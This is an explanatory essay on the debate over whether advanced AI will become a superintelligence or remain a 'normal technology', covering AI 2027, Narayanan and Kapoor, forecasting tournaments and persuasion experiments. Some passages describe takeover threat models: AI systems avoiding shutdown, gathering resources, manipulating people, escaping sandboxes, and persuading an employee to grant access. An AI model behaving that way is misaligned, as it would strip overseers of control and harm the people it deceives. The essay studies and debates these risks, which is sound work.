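# The debate over whether advanced AI is a coming superintelligence or a normal technology

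## What the disagreement is about

People who study and build artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what kind of technology it is becoming. Some expect AI systems to become autonomous agents far more capable than people, perhaps within a few years. Others expect AI to be a powerful tool that people control, with effects that spread over decades, as those of electricity did. The argument is older than today's AI, but two texts published eleven days apart in April 2025 gave it its present form.

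*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a dated narrative about a fictional company that uses its AI systems to do AI research until, during 2027, they surpass all humans at all tasks. It predicts that superhuman AI will change the world more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. In one of its two endings, the race between companies and countries continues, and in the other it slows. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, had left OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, because he thought it was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025).

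The date in the title of *AI 2027* is the year its authors thought most likely, but their medians (the year by which each thought the event as likely as not) ranged from 2028 to 2031. Later in 2025, they moved them to between 2030 and 2035. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, explained the choice as a trade-off. A vague forecast is more likely to come true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to think about, even if each is improbable. So if 2027 passes without a superintelligence, the scenario will have been wrong, but that will count less against the view behind it.

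The other text is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay that Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect AI to transform economies and societies over decades, because organisations, habits and laws change slowly however fast the software improves. They think people can and should keep control of AI, and that this will require neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough.

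### The terms

Developers make an AI model by setting up a very large network of adjustable numbers and letting a computer tune them on examples until the output is useful, rather than by writing the program line by line. A large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, learns from an enormous body of text to estimate which words are likely to come next, and it produces text by repeating that prediction. In later stages, tens of thousands of people rate the outputs so that developers can train the model further, as Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) note in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*.

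Developers also write down the goals and rules they want a model to follow, and train it on them. Kokotajlo and colleagues stress that the company can then observe the model's behaviour but has no sure way to look inside and check whether the training instilled them. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system's behaviour match what its developers or users intend. Control means keeping a system within limits from outside, for instance through monitoring or restricted access, whether or not it is aligned.

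Engineers use "agent" to mean an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or using websites. A coding agent that receives a fault report might read the files, change the program, run the tests and try again. For Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, an intelligent agent must also build and revise its own picture of a changing world and design new goals. This difference causes a good deal of misunderstanding, because an impressive coding agent meets the engineers' definition but may not meet the stricter one.

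Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. The Star's column fairly calls it "a fuzzy term", since some definitions require a single system that can do all economically valuable work and others require much less. For a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), three of the *AI 2027* authors and Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote the normal technology essay, settled on "strong AGI", which they defined as systems that learn, adapt, cope with new situations and work on their own at least as well as top humans, and that do virtually everything humans can do, faster and cheaper. The two sides still disagreed about how AGI could be developed. Narayanan and Kapoor regard it as a joint property of a system and its surroundings, so no laboratory could simply build it and release it. It would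 have to develop through long contact with the real world, at the real world's pace. The *AI 2027* authors see no such limit once AI systems can do AI research.

Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual conception of it is incoherent. They prefer to compare AI with general-purpose technologies such as electricity or the internet, which the whole economy uses and which prompt further inventions.

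An "inflationary" account of AI credits it with more intelligence or agency, and a "deflationary" account credits it with less. In a debate about the future, using these labels prejudges the answer, because an inflated forecast is by definition too big. "Superintelligence view", "normal technology view" and "social-technology view" are plainer names that assume less about which side is right. Among philosophers, the original labels can be fairly neutral. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends inflationism, which in that paper is a position on whether language models have minds, against critics who point to the models' erratic failures or to the way training produced them. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) uses "deflationary" differently, for definitions of AGI that aim only at a shared vocabulary.

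### Who holds what

Most of the positions differ on whether AI will soon act as an autonomous agent with superhuman abilities and on whether that would be good.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, hold the hopeful version of the superintelligence view. They expect superintelligent systems soon and think they could do enormous good. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a critical reading of an essay by each man, argues that Altman presents AGI as the next in a long series of human ages, while Amodei presents it as a faster way to reach a future humanity was already heading toward. This is an opponent's interpretation, but it is close to Altman's own phrase "glorious future", which *AI 2027* quotes.

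Hope and fear about AI coexist within the companies building it, and sometimes within one person. In *Import AI 458*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) described AI as one of the best ways for humanity to advance itself, but thought it "hubris or insanity" to suppose that building it carries no risk. He added that AI might become independent and develop its own successor.

On the fearful side, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence would kill everyone. Kokotajlo fears the same kind of outcome but is less certain of it. He and his co-authors wrote a grim ending and a more hopeful one from roughly the same premises. Like Altman and Amodei, all three think that AI far more capable than people is coming, probably soon.

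Narayanan and Kapoor reject the forecast. They do not think that AI will be meaningfully more capable than people who work with AI, so the question of whether a superhuman agent would be good or bad is much less urgent for them, though still relevant. In the joint statement, they agree that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all, and that rapid gains in capability out of public view would be dangerous.

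The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans hold the social-technology view. They also reject the forecast, at least for large models, but for different reasons. They see a large model as a way of organising what people have already written and recorded, comparable to print, markets or bureaucracies. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi call it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They and their colleagues accept that a machine of some other design might one day be such an agent. They also consider electricity an inexact comparison, because it does not itself store or rearrange human knowledge.

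The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go furthest, arguing in *The AI Con* (2025) that companies have largely oversold AI, that language models string together plausible text without understanding it, and that talk of superintelligence helps sell these models. They consider the question of whether a superhuman agent would be good a distraction from harms the industry already causes.

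Zvi Mowshowitz, who fears advanced AI, divides the debate differently. In *The Three AI Pills* (2026), he sorts people by how capable they expect AI to become, because he thinks sincere disagreements about AI usually come down to that. This works well for Yudkowsky at one end and Bender and Hanna at the other, but less well for Narayanan and Kapoor. They accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, and dispute what happens once a capability is used outside the laboratory. Mowshowitz is still partly right about them, because they also make a forecast about capability. They expect that for at least the next 50 years there will be many jobs in which people outperform the best AI systems.

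### "Normal" does not mean minor

The normal technology view holds that AI will have large effects, and Narayanan and Kapoor have tried to keep it from being classed as scepticism. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that their view could count as sceptical only inside the Silicon Valley bubble. They place their expectations about work at the more aggressive end of what economists in the field predict. They think AI could automate most cognitive tasks in the long run, much as the Industrial Revolution automated most physical work. In the joint statement, both groups agree that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet.

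Normal technologies have also done plenty of damage. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, lists problems that have been normal in the history of technology: financial bubbles, monopolies that governments have to break up or restrain, lost jobs, and chaotic early periods before safety rules catch up.

Some readers think the word "normal" is wrong. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the word hardly describes a view that allows for a gradual path to something like AGI within a few decades, with machines replacing people in much of what they do. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but say they kept "normal" to mark a contrast with the idea that AI is an exception to everything before it. The complaint is stronger against the title than against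 the view itself, because they expect humans to keep an advantage in many jobs for 50 years.

### One set of facts, two readings

By August 2026 AI systems could do things that had recently sounded fanciful. Mowshowitz quotes Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, who is frustrated that people still debate whether AI might make mathematical breakthroughs on its own, or break out of a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and hack on the internet, questions he considers settled. In May that year Thompson reported average economic growth, unemployment under 5 percent in the United States, and rising pay for radiologists, whose jobs had looked easy to automate. He quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that AI still cannot work without supervision or do any job from 2022 from end to end. These accounts are compatible, because a system may find a proof that eluded mathematicians and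 still be unlikely to run an office well alone for a month. The joint statement had allowed for this mixture, with AI matching experts on most existing tests within a few years and perhaps still failing to book a flight reliably in 2029.

Facts like these mostly don't move people from one camp to the other. Narayanan and Kapoor explain this by calling each position a worldview, meaning a set of assumptions, vocabulary, ways of reading evidence, methods, predictions and perhaps values, in which each part supports the rest.

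*AI as Normal Technology* assumes that AI resembles earlier technologies closely enough for the old patterns to hold, unless specific evidence points the other way. On this view, a new model only begins a long process of building products and changing workplaces. Actual use is therefore a better measure than test scores, and by that measure change looks gradual, which supports the assumption. *AI 2027* starts with the abilities of AI systems, especially the ability to do AI research, and treats trends in those abilities as the most important evidence. Slow adoption in 2026 doesn't count against this view, because *AI 2027* expects ordinary, gradual change until shortly before strong AGI. Both worldviews therefore predict an uneventful economy for now, so observing one can do little to decide between them.

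In July 2025, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop where they tried to find strong disagreements about the near term. To their surprise, they found none, although they disagreed wildly about the long run.

Direct argument has gone no better. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people using simple tools at forecasting events such as elections. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, answered that evolution on the African savanna never selected for forecasting, so there is no reason to think human brains are anywhere near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this missed the point, because they had measured human ability by what people can do with tools and training, not by what brains can do alone. When Alexander and his co-authors ask for a concrete picture of 2035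 or 2045, Narayanan and Kapoor decline, because they consider such scenarios meaningful only within the other worldview.

Each camp also has an explanation for the other's beliefs. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply from the fearful side, attributes the popularity of the normal technology essay mainly to the wish that it were true. Farrell and Shalizi trace the superintelligence view to the science fiction of the 1990s. Either explanation could be accurate whether or not the belief it explains is correct.

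The notion of a worldview explains a lot, but it can protect a position from evidence. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that people should not adopt their view because GPT-5, an OpenAI model, disappointed many users in 2025, or abandon it if a breakthrough came tomorrow. This is consistent, since their argument concerns what happens after a capability exists, but it leaves unclear what would count against them. Their clearest answer is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. If that happens, they say, it becomes more likely that their whole thesis is wrong. *AI 2027* is also hard to refute, because its dates can be moved back without changing the rest. Both groups seem aware of the problem, and in the joint statement they said they were working together on measurements that could tell the two futures apart before either arrives.

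## The case that AI could become a superintelligence

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, published an early version of the argument that machines could come to outthink people. His paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Yudkowsky and Soares restated it for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

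The case comes down to five premises:

1. Intelligence is a general capacity, and machines can have more of it than people.
2. Current methods of building AI, or their successors, will produce machines that do.
3. AI that does AI research will speed up further gains.
4. Greater intelligence brings greater power.
5. Nothing guarantees that such a system will want what people want.

Someone can accept all five and still be hopeful, as Altman and Amodei are, by trusting engineers to supply what nothing guarantees.

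### Why supporters accept each premise

Yudkowsky and Soares describe intelligence as two kinds of work: predicting what will happen, and steering events towards a chosen outcome. Nothing in that description requires a brain. Bostrom gives physical reasons to doubt that brains are near the limit of intelligence. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips run through billions of cycles in that time. Computers can also grow to fill a warehouse because they don't have to fit inside a skull. Bostrom distinguishes three ways a machine could surpass people. It could think as people do but much faster, it could combine a great many ordinary minds working together, or it could think better, as people think better than chimpanzees.

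The premise about methods has a poor record. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Later authors have been more careful. Bostrom did not bet on a single technique, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not insist that large language models will lead to superintelligence. This caution makes the premise hard to refute, because the failure of one method does not rule out later ones. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, does commit to a timeline. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its summer 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, puts the start of a self-improvement loop two to ten years away.

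Bostrom offers a simple equation for that loop. A system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it, weighted by the quality of that effort, divided by how hard it is to improve. While people do the improving, the effort grows slowly. Once the system does most of the work itself, the effort grows with its intelligence. If improvement stays equally hard, intelligence then grows exponentially. If improvement gets harder in step with the gains, intelligence grows only linearly, and there is no explosion. The outcome therefore depends on how quickly improvement gets harder, which the equation doesn't settle. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the automation of AI research to increase gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement arrives. The AI Futures Project agrees that nothing in its model is discontinuous, but replies that continuous change can still be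 dangerously steep, like the face of Mount Everest.

Bostrom lists the skills that a superintelligence could use to gain power: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we can expect a superintelligence to defeat us without knowing how it would do so, just as a beginner can expect to lose to a strong chess program without being able to predict its moves.

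The last premise rests on what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very capable system need not arrive at human values. Many different goals would also give it reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Yudkowsky and Soares think that present training methods make the problem worse, because developers cannot choose the goals a system develops in training. Good had also seen the difficulty, and called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

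### Intelligence, capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly criticize the premises about intelligence and power. In the second part of their Knight Institute essay, they dispute the familiar picture of species ranked from least to most intelligent, with AI advancing far beyond the top. They object that intelligence is not well defined, particularly between species, and that nobody can measure it on a single scale.

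"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that intelligence is the wrong thing to measure. It says AI's effects depend on power, which it defines as the ability to modify one's environment. Human biology has hardly changed since prehistory, yet modern humans can alter the planet's climate. By the standards of people without technology, they are already "superintelligent" because of their accumulated knowledge and tools. The paper treats AI as another of those tools, so it compares AI with people who use AI and finds no useful sense in which AI is the more intelligent of the two.

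The argument from history is limited because it shows only that power can grow enormously while brains stay the same. It can't show what would happen if the equivalent of the brain improved too. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, the critical reply from 2026, makes a related point by asking where the technology came from, if not from intelligence. It also responds to the observation that the most powerful people are rarely the cleverest by pointing out that powerful people hire the physicists. Intelligence may be necessary for power but not sufficient, which would still make premise 4 worrying.

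The same critic says that comparing AI with AI-assisted people has a built-in result, because every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the people using it. This is mostly right, since a person who can always accept the AI's answer can hardly do worse than the AI alone. A more informative test is whether performance drops when the person leaves, and in chess it no longer does. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, argued for years afterwards that a human with a computer beats the strongest computer, but the critic estimates that the human had become useless by about 2013.

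Narayanan and Kapoor think chess is a misleading guide to how AI will perform at other work. Machines dominate chess because it rewards fast sequential calculation, which most real work does not. Where a job does need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and people keep control of the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that human limitations will let AI far surpass people, as it did in chess, in relatively few real-world cognitive tasks.

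The critic cites protein structure prediction, a good counterexample to the claim about human limits. People's methods for predicting the shape of a protein had levelled off at about 40 percent accuracy, and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90 percent. Machines have also produced new proofs for problems on which mathematicians had spent years. It is hard to attribute either result to people just working a little slowly. But AlphaFold is a tool that biologists use, with no power of its own, so it does not count against the claim about control.

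The claim about control is the more important one. Narayanan and Kapoor restate the fear behind the superintelligence view without mentioning intelligence. In their version, AI systems become more capable, their capability brings them power, and people then lose control of them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep rising, which leaves two ways to prevent that loss of control. People on the superintelligence side doubt that anyone can keep an arbitrarily capable system from gaining power, so they try to use alignment to ensure that a powerful system would not act against people. Narayanan and Kapoor would keep capable systems from gaining power by limiting what those systems are in a position to do.

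"AI as Normal Technology" acknowledges that its plan for keeping AI under human control is much easier to carry out if AI is not meaningfully more capable than people with AI assistance, and easier still if fears of superhuman persuasion prove unfounded. How far AI can surpass people, and at which tasks, therefore matters to both sides.

### Whether superintelligence is a meaningful idea

The AI Futures Project answers the objection that intelligence is not well defined by citing a joke paper from 2017, by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the usual objections to superintelligence to argue that no machine could be larger than a human. Size is not well defined either, because weight, height and volume can give different rankings. A snake forty feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person by one measure and smaller by another. But a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. The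 group thinks intelligence works the same way. There may be no answer to whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, but he was more intelligent than a tree shrew, and anyone who ignored this would make bad predictions about both Mozart and the shrew.

This is a good reply to the claim that a quality with many dimensions can't be present to an extreme degree, but it doesn't address the argument that AI should be compared with people who use AI. The group isn't sure how much depends on the point, since Narayanan and Kapoor agree that dangerously capable AI is worth discussing under some name.

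A superintelligence could be conceivable but impossible to build. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that in many fields people already perform close to the best that anyone could, because the rest is chance. The AI Futures Project accepts that such limits exist but questions why they would fall exactly at the human level. It compares treating the current champion as the limit to seeing that the fastest human runs at 25 miles an hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light. A few people are far more talented than the rest, so the best person in a city of a million usually beats the best in a village of a hundred, and better tools raise the record further.

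A commenter who agreed with the piece's overall conclusion pointed out a flaw in these examples. Athletic records improve by smaller and smaller margins, as one would expect near a limit. To show that AI is different, one would have to show that it depends on something with more room to grow, such as the number of transistors that fit in a building. The group's fallback argument avoids this problem. It writes that even if AI never exceeded the brightest humans, people would face minds of that quality running many times faster, in as many copies as anyone cared to make. Those are Bostrom's first two kinds of superintelligence, and neither requires better-than-human thinking.

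### The forecasting prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions specific enough to check. One, which Scott Alexander disputed, is that AI won't become meaningfully better than trained people at predicting political events such as elections, above all when those people work in teams and have basic software to help them. The other is that AI will not be able to meaningfully outperform them at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They admit that making these predictions precise takes some care, since it is unclear how much allowance to make for small human failings such as poor calibration (giving probabilities that are systematically too high or too low) or running out of patience.

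Narayanan and Kapoor's reason is what statisticians call irreducible error. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event's true chance is *p* and the forecaster says *f*, the average score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². The first term is the irreducible error, which is 0.21 when the true chance is 70 percent. Skill can reduce only the second term, the forecaster's own error, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this is already small for trained people.

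However, the "true chance" depends on what a forecaster could find out. Someone who reads a document that nobody else has read may face a less uncertain question than everyone else. This matters because AI forecasters are best at reading. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster describes the AI forecasting company Preseen's system working through election results in Amharic and checking Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. He thinks it does in half an hour what would take him a week. A year earlier he had doubted that AI could compete, and he has since worked with Preseen.

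The closest test of the prediction comes from the forecasting platform Metaculus, which runs tournaments for forecasting bots, most of which are language models with software for searching the news. A team of ten professional forecasters answers some of the same questions, and the bots can't see their answers. In the tournament from January to April 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 questions, and the professionals answered 99 of them. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, combined their forecasts, and compared this bot team with the professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the next round and the scores since 2024. A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

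| Tournament | Bot team's score against the professionals | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In mid-2025 the professionals were far ahead, but a year later their lead was too small to distinguish from chance. The teams may still differ, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the spring score, −4.87 to 2.37, allows a modest lead on either side. Individual people also still did better than individual bots. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer.

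AI has done better in other contests, but they are weaker tests of the prediction. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on September 5th, 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup against hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. The human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the questions resolve within about four months. *Tetlock Among the Machines* compares results in such tournaments to exhibition matches.

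ForecastBench, an ongoing test, compares AI forecasters with "superforecasters", people who have beaten their peers over many questions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On questions from prediction platforms, which often require judgement about one-off events, Cassi's system was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has had to extrapolate since then, which becomes less reliable with time. It planned to collect new predictions in autumn 2026.

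On this evidence, the forecasting prediction still holds, but barely, because AI has matched trained teams without meaningfully beating them. None of these contests is limited to geopolitics. The Metaculus questions ranged from elections to Tesla's deliveries, and the prediction might hold in some fields but not others.

Both sides should also have expected AI to draw level with human forecasters at some point. It will stop at about their level or slightly above it if people are already near the limit, and keep improving if they aren't. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander puts the odds at about 70 to 30 in favour of AI going far beyond the best humans. The evidence against him includes a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 percent on sports results and 6 percent on film takings. He answers that leagues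 deliberately make sport hard to predict, using salary caps and drafts to keep the teams even, so a small gain there may reflect a lot of skill. That's plausible, but it doesn't show where the limit is for elections or wars. Even the AI Futures Project allows, in a footnote, that human forecasting might already be at its limit.

These tournaments mostly leave out conditional questions, such as what would happen if a government adopted a policy, which governments want answered. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI did significantly worse on such questions, and that in late 2026 the experts Alexander spoke to still thought it worse than top superforecasters. Conditional questions may be a better test of whether intelligence leads to power, since a system has to know what its actions would lead to in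 order to steer events.

Prediction markets offer a small example of how forecasting can lead to power. The Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. The developer is one of the biggest winners among a very large number of gamblers, so the story proves little about skill. But the money did go to the developer, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

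### The persuasion prediction

The best evidence on persuasion is a set of four experiments by researchers at Oxford University, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. They compared each persuader's effect with that of a chat unrelated to politics.

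In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI shifted opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary online workers did, and by 5.6 points more than people who had come through a four-round persuasion tournament. It also beat 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters' effect on opinions rose by one point, which may have been chance, and AI still led by 4.1 points. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm trailed AI by 5.9 points.

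The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points only when the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in 95 seconds. Under the restriction, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims predicted the persuasive effect very closely, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants were almost completely unable to tell which persuaders were making false claims.

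In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the neutral chat, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

None of this refutes the prediction as Narayanan and Kapoor worded it. Changing one's mind about a policy in a survey requires no sacrifice, and people often give to charity gladly. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test, in which a language model tried to talk people into donating a £20 bonus, on the grounds that people donate to charity of their own accord and that such a test is little evidence of whether AI could get someone to do something dangerous. The objection applies even more to a £1 donation. Hackenburg and colleagues also describe the donation as low-stakes, and say that AI's persuasiveness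 may differ when more is at stake.

The results count more against the broader idea behind the prediction than against the prediction itself. Narayanan and Kapoor gave persuasion as an example of a field in which people are already near the limit, but in these conversations people were not. The highest of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was 4 points below the AI's average. Narayanan and Kapoor also said that speed is irrelevant in most areas, but here the AI's whole advantage seems to have come from speed. *Tetlock Among the Machines* attributes AI's success in forecasting to much the same thing. If AI can beat experts at two tasks that seemed to depend on judgement just by doing more work, then tasks like chess may be more common than Narayanan and Kapoor thought.

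They could fairly answer that the contest excluded the comparison they care about, which is between AI and people using AI. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, so the debaters worked without AI. A debater with access to a chatbot would presumably have done as well as the chatbot. But that is true by construction, and it does little to reassure the person being argued with.

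How worrying these results are depends on what the persuasion is for. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the first three experiments, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. A new £1 offer four and a half months after the fourth experiment showed no lasting effect on donations from either AI or human persuasion. This fading seriously limits what persuasion can do for an election campaign, but it is much less reassuring if the worry is that an AI could talk an employee into giving it access to something, because that only has to work once. None of these experiments tested people who had instructions to refuse and something to lose.

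### What would count as AGI

To judge whether AI has reached human level in general, people first have to agree on what they are measuring. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Whether a machine meets this definition depends on the economy as well as the machine, because the economy determines which work is valuable. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that when people automate a task, its price tends to fall and workers move on to tasks that machines can't yet do. The list of valuable tasks therefore keeps changing, and the threshold for AGI in this sense keeps moving further away, even if machines one day do everything that people are paid for now.

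A definition can avoid this by considering only what a system can do. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose that demonstrating the required abilities should be enough, even if no one has deployed the system, because deployment also depends on laws and public acceptance. Someone still has to choose the demonstration, and convenient ones tend to be narrow. One Metaculus question defines "human-machine intelligence parity" by exam problems in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave it a 95 percent chance by 2040, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the definition too weak to be very informative about AI's effects.

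The search for a decisive test of AI has been compared to climbing a mountain with false summits. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research got its name, hoped that ten people could make significant progress in two months. For decades afterwards, researchers aimed to pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Language models can now arguably do so, but they lack most of the abilities that people had expected such a machine to have.

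In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that no threshold of capability will bring sudden effects. This fits their view that AGI depends on both a system and its surroundings. If they are right, a government would learn very little from an announcement that a laboratory had achieved AGI. If AGI instead depends on the system alone, a company could reach it without anyone outside knowing, and the loop of self-improvement could begin before anyone had adapted.

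The forecasting bots make both positions look reasonable. Their ability depends partly on what developers add to a language model. The best bots use news searches, unusual data and several other models, whose answers they combine. But these additions needn't take long to build. Jeffrey Liang, whose bot won the Metaculus Cup, told the Hindustan Times that making it had taken him less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars. Forecasting is an unusually easy case, though, because developers can rerun it on past events, which they can't do with the work of a hospital. They can give a bot old data and ask it about events whose outcomes are already known, as often as they like.

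The two sides therefore disagree most about AI research itself. If an AI system has to learn its work on the job, it would learn AI research in an AI company's own laboratory. The AI Futures Project expects these companies to start using their own models for research quickly, since they are lightly regulated and know the technology better than anyone. A company might then be able to provide most of the environment its system needs to learn in.

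## What "normal technology" means

In their Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor write that "AI is normal technology," in contrast to the idea of a coming superintelligence. They mean this as a description of current AI, a prediction about AI in the foreseeable future, and a prescription for how people should treat it. People who debate the claim can easily misunderstand each other, because one may be attacking the prediction while another defends the description.

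### Three claims in one sentence

As a description, "normal technology" means that AI today is a tool, and that thinking of it as a humanlike intelligence doesn't help anyone understand its effects on society. But a footnote leaves open whether an individual user might benefit from thinking of a particular system as an intern or a tutor.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that people will still control AI when it is far more advanced than today, and that its largest effects will take decades. They present this as the "median outcome", so they accept that events could be more or less dramatic, and they do not assign probabilities to the alternatives.

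*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that its view is as much a prescription as a prediction, because human choices could still produce radically different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*. The prescription is that people should keep control of AI and treat it as they treat other powerful technologies. Whether the prediction comes true depends partly on whether they do. If companies carelessly gave AI systems a lot of power and then lost control of them, the prediction would have failed, but the prescription would still look like good advice.

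One can accept some of these claims and reject others. Kokotajlo and his co-authors agree with the description, that AI is a normal technology, until strong AGI arrives, but they reject the prediction. The 2026 reply *AI Is Not Normal Technology* does nearly the reverse. It rejects the idea that AI is merely a new tool, but it considers Narayanan and Kapoor closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, and it allows that their policy conclusions may be correct. It supports some of the same policies for the opposite reason, arguing that defenders must keep up with attackers because AI isn't normal.

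Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, makes a narrower claim. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk to historians, he says people are adopting generative AI in the most normal way imaginable, even a boring one. This claim is about how people behave, so it is compatible with almost any view of what AI might become.

The guide also divides the view into an economic part and a safety part. The economic argument is that better capabilities won't remove the barriers that slow a technology's spread. The safety argument is that people can control AI without first solving alignment, and that controlling it doesn't seem especially hard. Narayanan and Kapoor say that someone can coherently accept one argument without the other. This may be the more useful division in practice, because a bank planning its use of AI for the next five years can rely on the economic argument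 without deciding whether anyone could control a system much more capable than today's.

### The default rule

All three claims rest on an assumption that Narayanan and Kapoor state near the end of their essay. AI obviously differs from past technologies, but they assume it is similar enough for well-established patterns to apply, "in the absence of specific evidence to the contrary". One such pattern is that new technologies spread slowly through an economy. The assumption therefore puts the burden of proof on someone who says AI will transform hospitals within two years, not on someone who expects it to take decades.

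*AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that the comparison with electricity assumes its own conclusion. The history of electricity may show that general-purpose technologies take time to reshape economies, but it can't show that AI is one of them rather than something new. The paper argues that earlier technologies complemented human thought, while AI emulates it. It also objects to reasoning from failed predictions of upheaval, because, taken to its limit, that reasoning would mean no change could ever be greater than those before it.

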